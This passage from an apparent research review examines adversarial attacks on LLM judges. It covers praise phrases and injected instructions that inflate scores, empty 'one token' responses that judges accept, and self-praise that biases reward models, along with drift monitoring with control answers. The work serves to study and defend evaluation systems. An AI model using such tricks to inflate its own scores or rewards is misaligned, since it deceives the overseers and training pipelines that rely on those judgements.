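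One way to check whether ranks created the original gap is to measure how much of the possible improvement each attack achieved. On overall summary quality, the scoring phrase covered about 80% of the distance from FlanT5-XL's original average score to the maximum of 5, while the comparison phrase covered less than 3% of the distance from a 50% win probability to 100%. The corresponding figures are about 82% and 8% for overall dialogue quality, and 42% and 14% for summary consistency.

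The gap remains on all three measures of quality, so Raina and colleagues' result on FlanT5-XL doesn't depend on their use of ranks. Its size varies a lot, though. On consistency, the scoring attack did about three times as well as the comparison attack, whether measured in ranks or as a share of the available room for improvement.

The best measure also depends on what the operator does with the judgements. Someone running a leaderboard cares about rank, even if the scores differ by only hundredths of a point. An examiner with a fixed pass mark cares about the score itself, because a student who rises from 4 to 6 may pass without overtaking anyone.

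### What a fair test would need

A fair test of the two formats would meet five conditions:

1. Both formats use the same original answers and the same opponents. Under scoring, the judge scores the opponent as well.
2. The experimenter converts scores into preferences and counts flips in both formats, preferably reporting the average rise in score too.
3. The experimenter states a tie rule in advance. Wang and colleagues, for example, count a tie as half a correct answer, and unrounded expected scores avoid most ties altogether.
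4. The judge also evaluates the unattacked pairs, several times if its verdicts vary, so that the experimenter can subtract ordinary errors and random changes.
5. The attacker develops a separate attack for each format with equal effort.

The last condition needs some care because separate attacks produce different edited answers. To tell a weak attack from a robust format, the experimenter can judge both sets of edited answers in both formats. If an attack developed against scores also wins comparisons, the original comparison attack was probably weak.

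Both attacks also need a large enough search budget. Tamber and colleagues let their search test 256 candidate edits per step for up to 512 steps, and found that models could look misleadingly robust with a smaller budget. Allowing each attacker the same number of calls to the judge may still not make the comparison fair, because a score gives an attacker more feedback than a verdict alone. A strict test would therefore give both attackers the judge's probabilities.

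Published comparisons of the formats meet these conditions only in part:

| Test | Same opponents | Same outcome counted | Ties | Unattacked baseline | Separate attacks, equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raina and colleagues | Yes | Yes, rank | Rare with expected scores | Yes | Yes, but with a small search |
| Li and colleagues | No opponent under scoring | No | Forced choice under comparison | Under scoring only | Separate templates, limited searches |
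| *Turning Bias into Bugs* | No opponent under scoring | No | Allowed under comparison | Original verdict | Yes, 25 rounds each |
| Tripathi and colleagues, flips | Yes | Yes, flips | Unclear for scores | Original verdict | No, single rewrites |
| Tripathi and colleagues, broken rules | Yes | Yes, accuracy | Probably errors under scoring | Yes | No, single rewrites |

In their test with misleading answers, Jeong and colleagues also use the same pairs for both formats and measure accuracy in both, but no attacker adapts to the format.

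Raina and colleagues come closest to a fair test, although their judges are old and their comparison attack was weak. Li and colleagues could improve RobustJudge with little extra computation. For its 600 translations, each judge would need 600 extra calls to score the reference answers and 1,200 to compare the unattacked pairs in both orders. The results would show how often the attacked translation outscored the reference and how many of the comparison failures the attack caused.

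## Why would a second answer make the judge harder to fool?

There are three common explanations for why pairwise comparison resisted the original phrases so well. A phrase may have to work against every possible rival answer to win comparisons. Order swapping may require the attacker to make the judge pick the first answer in one pass and the second in the other. The second answer may also give the judge something to compare the attacked answer with. Existing experiments can at least partly test each explanation.

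### Does a phrase have to work against every rival?

Raina and colleagues suggest that a scoring judge is easy to fool because the attacker only has to find an unfamiliar phrase that makes the judge output a high number. A comparing judge also sees a second answer, so the phrase has to work whatever that answer contains. For an article with 16 summaries, a phrase has to work on 16 texts to fool the scoring judge every time, but on 240 pairings of an attacked summary with another summary to fool the comparing judge every time.

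This requirement doesn't always make an attack harder. In the Bradley–Terry model, a phrase that makes a text look better raises its chance of winning against every rival, so an attacker would need to do nothing extra. The explanation holds only if the phrase's effect depends on the rival. In that case, a phrase should work best against texts like those used in the search and lose much of its effect against others.

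The paper's appendix allows a rough check because it reports win probabilities separately for texts from the two sources used in the search and for texts from other sources. The table shows how many percentage points each four-word phrase added on FlanT5-XL.

| Texts and criterion | Both texts from searched sources | Both texts from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval, overall | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| SummEval, consistency | 6.6 | 6.9 |
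| TopicalChat, overall | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| TopicalChat, continuity | 4.9 | 3.5 |

With unfamiliar sources, the phrases did no worse on summaries and lost between one and two points on conversations. Even with familiar sources, the largest gain was under seven points, so a failure to carry over to new sources can't explain why the comparison attack was weak.

But the phrases might have worked well only on the exact texts used in the search. This check couldn't detect that, because all the test texts, even those from familiar sources, came from articles and conversations that the search hadn't used. Measuring the win probability on the search texts would show whether they did.

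Other attacks suggest that an attacker can fool the judge without knowing the rival answer. Al Masoud and colleagues report very high success rates for JudgeDeceiver, whose attacker doesn't know the competing answers. Knowing the rival answer doesn't guarantee success either. The best attack in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* used it and still usually failed. These results are only loosely comparable because the judges and attacks differ.

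The kind of attack probably matters. Words that make a summary look more accurate may help it against one rival and not another, while an instruction to choose this answer applies whatever the other answer contains. If comparison is harder to manipulate because an attack has to work against every rival, that should mainly be true of attacks that try to make an answer look good.

### Does order swapping create opposite targets?

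In the original experiment, the judge answers A if it prefers the text shown first and B if it prefers the text shown second. With order swapping, the judge compares each pair twice, so the attacked text appears once in each position. To win both times, the phrase has to make A more likely in one pass and less likely in the other. An attacker facing a judge that gives scores always aims for the highest number on the scale.

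Raina and colleagues suggest that this may explain why comparison is robust, and they tested the idea in an appendix. They ran two new searches on FlanT5-XL for overall summary quality. The attacked summary always came first in one search and second in the other, so each phrase only had to make one answer more likely, A in the first search and B in the second. If the main obstacle were having to do both with the same phrase, both attacks should have worked much better than the original one.

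They worked about as badly. The table gives the average rank of the attacked summary, which is 8.50 without an attack.

| Length of phrase | Both positions | Always first | Always second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 7.48 | 6.17 | 9.52 |
| Three words | 6.97 | 6.81 | 8.54 |

The best of these results came from the single word for the first position, which raised the win probability from 41.5% to 50.0%. Adding more words didn't improve on this. With two words, the win probability for summaries from the searched systems was 35.0%, down from 45.4% with no phrase, and with three words the overall win probability was 47.1%. In the second position, the win probability was 58.5% with no phrase, 54.9% with one word and 62.6% with four, which gave a rank of 7.06. That is better than the original phrase's rank of 7.96 with four words, but slightly worse than its rank with three.

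The best first-position result achieves about 15% of the possible improvement in win probability, and the four-word second-position phrase achieves about 10%. The original search achieved at most 9%, compared with about 80% for the scoring phrase. Removing the opposite targets therefore closes very little of the gap, and Raina and colleagues conclude that some other aspect of comparison must contribute significantly to the gap.

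Their explanation has stayed in use longer than their test of it. In their 2026 survey, Al Masoud and colleagues still say that pairwise comparison is robust because it involves competing objectives that are hard to satisfy with a single phrase.

The test is limited to one judge, one criterion and one phrase for each position, and it uses the same greedy search that had already performed erratically. A better attack might benefit more from a fixed position. So opposite targets can't be the main reason this search failed, but they could still somewhat hinder a stronger attacker.

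Order swapping is still worth keeping because the judge tended to favor the summary that came second. With no phrase added, a summary won 41.5% of its comparisons when it came first and 58.5% when it came second. An attacker who could move a summary from first to second would gain 17 percentage points without changing a word, twice as much as the best phrase gained in either position.

The same experiment also weakens a simpler version of the first explanation, that scoring is vulnerable only because the attacker always aims for the same output token. When the attacked summary always comes first, the comparison attacker also has a fixed target, the letter A, and the attack still mostly fails. UniEval's resistance is further evidence against this version, since an attacker always aims to make UniEval answer "yes".

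A fixed target might still matter if it has the right meaning. On a 5-point scale, "5" stands for excellent work, whereas "A" is only a label for whichever text comes first. Most of the scoring phrases consist of praise, and a judge that has just read several such words may be more likely to print a 5, however it assesses the summary. An experimenter could test this by replacing the numbers with arbitrary letters, such as Q for the best grade. If the phrases then lost most of their effect, a link between praise and high numbers would be a large part of the explanation.

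### What does a comparison cancel out?

The third explanation is the most intuitive, though it doesn't explain everything. A judge that sees two answers can compare them instead of having to decide for itself what deserves a 3 and what deserves a 5.

Suppose the score of an attacked answer a is the sum of three parts:

score of a = q_a + L + e,

where q_a is the answer's quality as the judge sees it, L is the judge's leniency and e is the effect of the attack. An unattacked rival b has the score q_b + L. If a comparing judge acts on the difference, its preference for a is

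(q_a + L + e) − (q_b + L) = q_a − q_b + e.

The leniency cancels because it affects both answers equally. The attack affects only one answer, so all of it remains.

For example, suppose the attacked answer has a quality of 2, the rival has a quality of 4, and the attack adds 1.5 to the attacked answer's score. If the judge's leniency adds 0.5 to both scores, they are 4.0 and 4.5. If it adds 1, they are 4.5 and 5.0. The attacked answer trails by 0.5 in both cases, but would trail by 2 without the attack. Comparing the two answers cancels out the judge's leniency but not the effect of the attack.

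Even the first benefit doesn't require a pairwise comparison, since scoring both answers separately and subtracting gives the same result as long as the judge is equally lenient in both calls. In this simple form, a reference point makes verdicts steadier but no harder to manipulate. To explain the original result, the second answer must make e itself smaller, which it could do in at least two ways.

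One possible reason is that the attack phrase raises the judge's opinion of both answers. A comparing judge reads them in a single prompt, so praise attached to one could also improve its opinion of the other. If the phrase adds 1.5 to the attacked answer's score and 1.2 to its rival's, the difference moves by only 0.3, because comparison cancels the increase they share, just as it cancels a judge's general leniency.

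The other explanation is that the second answer exposes the phrase, since a few stray words at the end of a summary may look more like a mistake when the next summary ends normally. This could make the phrase less effective or even harmful to the summary, as with the two-word SummEval phrase that left summaries worse off than no attack.

An experimenter could distinguish these two explanations with the format Wang and colleagues tested, in which the judge sees two answers and scores each. If the phrase spills over, adding it should also raise the unattacked answer's score. If the contrast exposes the phrase, the unattacked answer's score should change little or not at all, and the attacked answer should gain less than it does when judged alone.

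### Is a rival as useful as a trusted reference?

If a second answer helps by giving the judge a standard, an answer the judge knows is good should help more. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* tests this without an attacker. Judges scored answers one at a time, with or without a reference answer written by GPT-4o, and the researchers checked whether the better answer in each pair got the higher score.

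On LLMBar's misleading pairs, the reference-guided prompt raised average accuracy from 65.0% to 71.7% for 11 open models and from 84.0% to 87.1% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. These pairs test whether an attractive style misleads the judge, not whether attack phrases do.

Some of the gain probably came from better instructions, since the reference-guided prompt also instructs the judge to check facts and mark down material the user didn't ask for. In the pairwise version of the experiment, the researchers tested similar instructions without a reference. The open models' accuracy on the misleading pairs was 61.7% with the basic prompt, 67.8% with the better instructions and 74.9% when the judge also had a reference. The instructions therefore accounted for nearly half of the improvement. If the same was true for scoring, the reference itself accounted for perhaps 3 or 4 of the 6.7 points.

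A rival answer is a poor substitute for a trusted reference, which made the same 11 models more accurate. With the basic prompt, they got 65.0% of the misleading pairs right when they scored the answers and 61.7% when they compared them.

This is probably because the judge doesn't know which of the two candidates to trust. Comparing a polished but wrong answer with an honest one can expose the faults of the first, but it can just as easily make the honest answer look weak. Labelling one answer as the reference removes that ambiguity. In RobustJudge, the competing answer is a good reference answer, but the judge sees it as another candidate and often picks the wrong one of the two.

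The quality of the reference matters too. Llama-3.1-70B averaged 83.2% across four datasets when it compared answers without a reference, and 85.6% with references from GPT-4o. With references from Tulu-2-7B, a much weaker model, it averaged only 83.4%. Even good references didn't always help. On LLMBar's ordinary pairs, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were less accurate with a reference (89.5%) than without one (90.5%).

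### Judges that ignore the reference

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They gave each judge a question, the correct answer and a response, and asked it to say YES only if the response reached the correct answer. None of the responses contained an answer. Some were just a blank space or a punctuation mark, and others were openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" with nothing after them.

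A judge that is given the correct answer should reject all of these responses. On average across ten of them and five sets of questions, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6%, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. Even Claude 4 Sonnet, one of the better judges, accepted a single blank space 57.7% of the time on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems.

These results show that a reference isn't enough to keep a judge from being fooled. Every version of the test included the correct answer, so we can't tell how much the reference helped. The judge also gave only YES or NO verdicts, and one with a longer scale might behave differently.

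In a further experiment that suggests what went wrong, Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the correct answer. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-72B accepted the empty responses.

| Questions | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (primary-school maths) | 87.6% | 0.0% |
| MATH (high-school maths) | 78.7% | 2.8% |
| AIME (olympiad-level maths) | 54.0% | 0.0% |
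| Multi-subject RLVR (general knowledge) | 51.4% | 4.9% |
| NaturalReasoning (open-ended questions) | 62.3% | 50.1% |

On maths, the problem almost disappeared. A plausible explanation is that the judge was comparing the correct answer with the question instead of the response. The correct answer always fits the question, so the judge says YES even when the response is empty. Without the question, the judge can only compare the correct answer with the response. If this explanation is right, a reference protects a judge only when the judge compares the response with it.

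The open-ended questions fit this explanation less well, because the judge still accepted half of the empty responses. Judges often need the question to interpret an open-ended answer, and Zhao and colleagues recommend removing it only for maths.

#### Letting the judge write its own reference

An operator without reference answers can ask the judge to write its own before it sees the candidates. Li and colleagues compared prompts with and without this step in their pairwise translation tests, and the results were mixed. The table gives the failure rate averaged over three attacks based on injected text.

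| Judge | Plain prompt | Arena-Hard prompt, with its own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 11.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0% | 15.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 61.7% |

With the Arena-Hard prompt, Mistral-7B could compare the attacked translation with its own and with a good rival translation, and it still chose the attacked one more often than not. The prompts differ in other ways, including their criteria and whether they ask for an explanation, so the changes in either direction may not come from having the judge write its own answer first. The researchers' tuned prompt also includes this step but protected Mistral-7B much better, so the rest of the wording must matter a great deal.

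### Robustness without a second answer

Training can make a judge robust even when it sees only one answer, as with UniEval. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6% of the empty responses, while a version that other researchers had trained on 160,000 labelled verdicts accepted 1.1%. Zhao and colleagues then added 20,000 training examples, each containing just the opening sentence of a solution and labelled as wrong, and the rate fell to 0.1%. None of the test responses appeared in the added examples.

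Most of that improvement came from the ordinary labelled verdicts, although the trained judges also used a different prompt, which may have helped. All of these judges had the correct answer, so the improvement was in how they used it.

Tamber and colleagues build a comparison into the training of models that score single texts. During training, the researchers alter a text in a way that shouldn't improve it and add a penalty if its score goes up:

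penalty = w · max(0, score of altered text − score of original text)²,

where w sets the strength of the penalty. A rise of 2 points costs four times as much as a rise of 1, while a fall costs nothing. The model has to learn not to reward the alteration, and afterwards it can score texts one at a time.

Training against one kind of attack often protected poorly against others, and training against several kinds together worked better. Tamber and colleagues also had to choose the alterations in advance, so a new attack could still succeed. But their results are consistent with those for UniEval. A second answer is one possible source of resistance, and a scoring judge can learn some of the same resistance in training.

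### Can one explanation cover both phrases and style?

The original phrases affected comparisons much less than scores, while Tripathi and colleagues' changes of tone affected comparisons more. A single explanation would have to show why seeing a second answer weakens the effect of the phrases but strengthens the effect of the changes of tone.

The cancellation argument can't explain a difference between the two formats, since it implies that the attack has the same effect in both. The idea that comparison turns small differences into clear winners better explains the effect of style. Yagubyan and Landesberg both found that judges picked winners between answers they had scored about equally.

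By that logic, the odd phrases should also have worked well, but they barely changed the win probability. FlanT5-XL gave the summaries almost the same scores, so even a small improvement should often have been enough to change the result of a comparison. The phrases therefore hardly improved the judge's assessment of the summaries in comparisons.

Contrast is a more promising explanation. Seeing two answers together may make their differences stand out, which would help or hurt an answer depending on whether the judge treats the difference as a merit or a flaw. For example, a confident tone looks more impressive beside a plain one, but a string of stray words looks more like an error beside a clean ending. When the judge sees only one answer, it has no clean ending to compare the stray words with, and they may raise the score if they happen to be words of praise.

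This explanation fits the results for the original phrases, the changes of tone and LLMBar's misleading answers. It also fits the finding that the newer judges mark down padding in comparisons, though Lukassen and colleagues didn't test whether the same judges penalise padding less when scoring one answer at a time.

Two findings don't fit this explanation. BITE also changes style, but it succeeded more often against scoring, though some of that difference could come from its looser definition of success for scoring. Injected instructions are harder to explain. An order to the judge should look obviously out of place beside a normal answer, yet answers containing one still win many comparisons. These orders probably work by changing the task the judge performs, in which case it doesn't matter how the two answers look side by side.

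A fairly inexpensive experiment could test whether contrast explains the results for both the odd phrases and the confident tone. The same judge would evaluate the same edited answers in three ways: scoring each answer alone, scoring both in one call, and choosing a winner. If contrast is the cause, moving from separate to joint scoring should already make the odd phrases less effective and the confident tone more effective. If the cause is having to choose, the scores should barely change, and the difference should appear only when the judge picks a winner.

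## Do absolute scores drift, and does that help an attacker?

A common argument for pairwise comparison is that LLM judges give poorly calibrated scores. This can mean that scores bunch on a few values, vary between runs, depend on how the prompt presents the scale, or change in meaning when the operator updates the judge or groups the answers differently. Bunching helps an attacker because a small rise in score can move an answer past many rivals. Drift mainly makes an attack harder to notice, and no study seems to have shown that it makes a judge easier to fool.

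### Scores that bunch together

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 models rate pairs of answers to 5,000 prompts, one answer at a time. Some judges gave even the worse answers an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. On a 5-point scale, a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters scored the better answer higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both answers the same score in 42.5%. A 10-point scale cut the ties to 27.1%.

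*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports a more extreme case, from a test in which successive versions of the same judges scored machine-learning research proposals. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals, so it could detect differences that its scores didn't reflect.

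Part of the problem comes from using the most likely score instead of the expected score. On RewardBench, Wang and colleagues found that using expected scores raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. Ties explain nearly all of the difference. Llama's most likely scores tied on 35% of pairs, and each tie earned half credit. Expected scores got 69% of those pairs right, which adds 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50), or about 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained. Asking the judge for an explanation first removed most of this benefit, because it then put more probability on a single score. Llama's accuracy with expected scores fell to 72.7%.

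When scores are bunched together, a small increase can move an answer far up the ranking. With Mistral-Small 3.2, an answer one point above the usual score would beat at least 93% of the proposals. But if a judge gives almost every answer the same score, the attacker's edit may not change its score either, and an answer that already has 8 out of 10 can gain only two more points. Expected scores break ties but don't necessarily spread the answers out. In the original experiment, for example, FlanT5-XL's scores were closely bunched.

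### Scores that change between runs

LLM judges often sample their output at random, so the same answer can get a different score each time. Girrbach and colleagues had LLM judges rate each answer ten times. A single rating matched the most frequent one in 70% to 80% of cases for the most consistent judges, but in only 40% to 50% for the least consistent.

Pairwise verdicts also vary between runs. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three judges three times with the same prompts and settings. It measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When the judges labelled single summaries as factually consistent or not, alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.79. When they compared pairs of conversations from MT-Bench, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.56. The most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all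 three runs for only 61.3% of pairs. The two tasks differ in more than their format, so these results don't show that comparison is less stable in general.

Someone who can resubmit an answer can benefit from this variation without any attack, by keeping the highest score. An operator can reduce the variation by averaging several runs or taking a majority vote. On the summaries, a majority of three runs was 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points more accurate than one run with the randomness turned off. But repetition reduces only random error, so an added phrase that raises the score in every run raises the average just as much.

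### Scores that depend on how the prompt presents the scale

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) kept each answer fixed and changed only the scoring prompt. They turned off random sampling, so score changes should come mostly from the prompt. The table gives the share of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 answers.

| Judge | Scale listed from 5 to 1 | Letter grades | Roman numerals | Reference answer marked 5 |
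|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 19.9% | 19.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 25.1% | 28.9% | 37.6% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 30.5% | 33.0% | 36.5% |

Some of the changes in the last column may be corrections, because a reference answer gives the judge new information. Changing the labels or their order adds no information, yet GPT-4o still changed about one score in five. Most of its changes were small, and the average difference across all the answers was 0.19 to 0.29 points.

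The judge is in effect answering a multiple-choice question, so the position of each option can matter. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated the five score descriptions so that each score appeared equally often in each position. An unbiased judge would then pick each position 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B picked the last 16.8% of the time and the first 27.8%. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria, reordering the criteria moved one average score by up to 0.80 points on a 5-point scale.

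These effects can also change which answer ranks first. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers per prompt, once by the average score over ten orders of the scale and once by the average over ten runs with the usual order. The top answer differed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may only be broken ties, because repeated runs without random sampling give nearly the same whole number each time. Telling the judge to ignore the order barely helped, but averaging over three orders gave about two-thirds of the available improvement in agreement with people.

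An attacker who controls only the submission can't choose how the operator presents the scale, and the presentation is the same for everyone judged with the same prompt. Score drift caused by the presentation therefore helps an attacker less than position bias in pairwise comparisons, which benefits one candidate at another's expense. The drift matters when an operator mixes scores from different prompts. The presentation could also change how well an attack phrase works, but Li, Dou and colleagues didn't test attack phrases.

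### Scores that change with the judge version or the batch

Zhang and Yang found that a newer version of a judge can score proposals higher or lower than the version before it. Qwen 3.6 scored the proposals 0.33 standard deviations higher than Qwen 3.5, while GPT-5.5 scored them 0.73 standard deviations lower than GPT-5.4. Across three open-weight updates, 37% to 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were replaced by others. This turnover was 12 to 35 percentage points higher than between runs of the same version.

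*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found similar shifts in essay grading. All five version changes altered the judges' strictness, by up to 133 points on the 1,000-point scale of Brazil's national secondary-school exam. A judge's correlation with human scores is a poor guide to its strictness. All 12 judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average strictness differed by as much as 219 points.

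A judge can also change its standard without an update if the operator puts many answers in one prompt to save money. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five small open-weight models judge the same 2,000 items in different random batches of 25. When the models identified harmful comments or graded short answers, changing the batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions, which was 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than trivial changes to the prompt caused. Overall accuracy barely moved because gains on some items offset losses on others. The effect was much smaller for star ratings of reviews, an easier task, at 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions.

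An attacker who submits several answers might also use one to influence the score of another if the judge grades them in the same batch. Replacing the other texts in a batch changed 9% to 26% of decisions. Xie and Alanwar didn't test this as an attack, but they cite earlier work in which injected instructions corrupted a model's answers to other items in the same prompt. Grading each answer in a separate call prevents this.

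### Separating a lenient judge from better or manipulated answers

Suppose the average score of student essays rises from 6.0 to 6.5 out of 10 between two terms. You can't tell from the average alone whether the essays improved, the judge became more lenient, or students found a way to manipulate it.

The operator can check for a change in the judge by re-scoring a fixed set of control answers:

rise due to the new answers = (new batch average − old batch average) − (control average now − control average before).

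Suppose 100 control essays averaged 6.2 last term. If the same essays now average 6.7, the formula gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the judge's leniency accounts for the whole rise. If they still average 6.2, the formula gives 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so the new essays account for the whole rise. If they average 6.5, leniency added 0.3 points and the new essays added 0.2.

The controls can show whether the judge or the essays changed, but not whether the essays improved or were manipulated. To check that, people could grade a random sample of essays from each term without knowing which term each came from. If they see no improvement, manipulation becomes more likely, although the students may only have drifted towards a style the judge scores highly. The distribution of scores also matters, because a five-point rise in a tenth of the essays is more suspicious than a half-point rise in all of them, though both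 raise the average by 0.5.

Drift can hide an attack completely. If the judge becomes 0.5 points stricter while manipulation adds 0.5 points, the average stays at 6.0 and nobody has an obvious reason to investigate. The controls would still fall to 5.7, which would show that something about the new essays had offset the stricter judge.

Smaller shifts take more controls to detect. If the changes in individual control scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average change across n controls has a standard error of 1/√n, which is 0.22 for 20 controls and 0.10 for 100. A shift of 0.2 would be hard to distinguish from noise with 20 controls but might be detectable with 100. In Sunkavalli's study, re-scoring 20 fixed essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest took about 100.

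The controls also need to resemble the answers they represent. Zhang and Yang measured a shift of 0.45 standard deviations from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 on their 48 control proposals, well below the 0.73 they found in the wider pool. Subtracting an average shift works only when the judge's scores have changed by about the same amount for all answers. Gemma's update made it stricter on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones, so no single correction could fit both.

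*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns this check into a continuous monitor with controls that people had already labelled. In one test, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. With 50 controls and one re-scored after every 20 new items, the monitor detected the change in 7% of runs. With 200 controls and one re-scored after every five items, it detected the change in 100% of runs on one dataset and 83% on another.

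Li's main alarm goes off only when quality seems to fall. That makes sense for catching a product that has gotten worse, but an attack that raises scores wouldn't trigger it. An operator worried about manipulation would also need to investigate unexplained score increases.

### Does drift make a judge easier to manipulate?

None of these studies of drift measures whether attacks succeed more often against a judge with less stable scores, so the link is still only an inference.

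An attacker can manipulate scores that don't drift. Raina and colleagues' scoring phrases worked on one fixed version of FlanT5-XL, with a fixed prompt and no random variation between runs. A repeatable judge can give the same inflated score every time.

The closest evidence on drift is an experiment by Zhang and Yang, who gave judges a sound proposal along with a note describing defects from a different one. The irrelevant note lowered the older Qwen judge's scores by 0.95 points on average but the newer one's by only 0.30. Both versions of Gemma lowered their scores by 0.27. An update can therefore change how strongly a judge reacts to authoritative but irrelevant text, though the update that made Qwen more lenient also made it less suggestible. The researchers supplied the notes themselves, and the notes lowered scores, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who wants to raise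 them.

An operator should still repeat attack tests after an update, since a judge that resisted an attack in one version may not resist it in the next. This also applies to pairwise judges. A uniform change in leniency affects both answers equally, but a change in which qualities the judge values can reverse the verdict. Zhang and Yang cite an earlier audit of pairwise judging that also found that different versions of a judge were not interchangeable.

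### Order effects and cycles in comparison

The order of two answers can affect a comparison much as the order of the scale affects a score. In *Reliability without Validity*, this bias on MT-Bench ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3-8B. With a bias of 0.192, answers in one position win about 69% of the time regardless of quality. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second summary on SummEval. In the 908 cases where the order affected its verdict, it chose the second summary in both orders 794 times and the first in both orders once.

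Long answers seem especially difficult to judge consistently. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports contradictory verdicts after an order swap in 78.7% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini on one dataset and 55.6% for GPT-5.2 on another. Lukassen and colleagues found that other recent judges do much better on other tasks. When verdicts contradict each other, the strict rule for order swapping stops the favoured position from deciding the winner, but it also lets a weak answer tie when it should have lost.

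Comparisons can also contradict each other across three or more answers. A judge may prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, which leaves no consistent ranking. It may also call a and b equal and b and c equal, but prefer a to c. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) counted how many sets of four or five answers contained at least one such contradiction, even with order swapping. It then added the judge's probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict.

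| Judge | Sets of four, separate verdicts → combined probabilities | Sets of five, separate verdicts → combined probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.4% → 8.1% | 54.7% → 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3% → 3.8% | 37.0% → 8.5% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% → 2.8% | 24.3% → 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.2% → 1.9% | 15.2% → 4.4% |

The rates are higher for sets of five partly because five answers contain ten groups of three, while four answers contain four such groups. If each group independently had a 3% chance of being inconsistent, about 12% of sets of four and 26% of sets of five would contain a contradiction, which is close to GPT-4o's results.

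Most of the contradictions involved ties, and true cycles were less common. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that swapping the order of two texts changed judges' verdicts mostly when the texts were close in quality. Judges that changed their verdicts more often also produced more contradictions among three texts (a correlation of 0.928). Much of what looks like circular preference may therefore be indecision about close pairs.

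True cycles matter most when a benchmark compares every answer with one fixed opponent. If the judge prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, then a wins when b is the opponent but loses when c is. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends tournaments because results against a single opponent can misrepresent how good a model is. An attacker who knows the fixed opponent could look for an answer that beats it without being better than the other entries. A tournament would make that harder, since the answer would have to beat many rivals.

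## What happens when manipulated judgements become training data or rewards?

When developers train a model on an LLM judge's verdicts, a manipulated verdict can change how that model answers many later prompts, whereas manipulating a benchmark or an exam usually produces one wrong result. The amount of harm depends on how the training pipeline uses the verdict.

Suppose a model writes four answers to one prompt, which a sound judge would score 6, 6, 7 and 4 out of 10. The weakest answer contains a few lines of self-praise, which raise its score to 10.

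### Comparisons that train a reward model

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's judgements. For each of 182,831 prompts, a model wrote two answers and a judge chose the less harmful one. The label recorded the probability the judge gave to each answer, so a narrow preference counted for less than a clear one. Anthropic added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained a reward model on the combined set. It then used reinforcement learning to train the model that would talk to users, called the policy, to write answers the reward model scored highly.

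Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, built a similar pipeline with Google's PaLM 2 models and added order swapping.

With one comparison per prompt, the self-praising answer can cause at most one wrong label. If the pipeline picks two of the four answers at random, it includes that answer only half the time. If the judge compared all six pairs, the answer would appear in three of them and would have to win each one separately.

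But comparison ends once the labels exist. A reward model usually learns from them by minimising

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

where r is the number the reward model gives an answer after reading only the prompt and that answer. Training widens the gap between chosen and rejected answers, and then the reward model scores new answers one at a time. Pairwise labelling therefore doesn't protect the later stage of training from attacks on single-answer scores.

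A bias in comparisons can also turn into score inflation. Suppose answers with self-praise beat otherwise equal answers in 60% of the labels. The reward model fits those labels best by giving self-praise a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and it adds that bonus even when it scores an answer on its own. The same could happen with a confident tone, which Tripathi and colleagues found sways comparisons more than scores.

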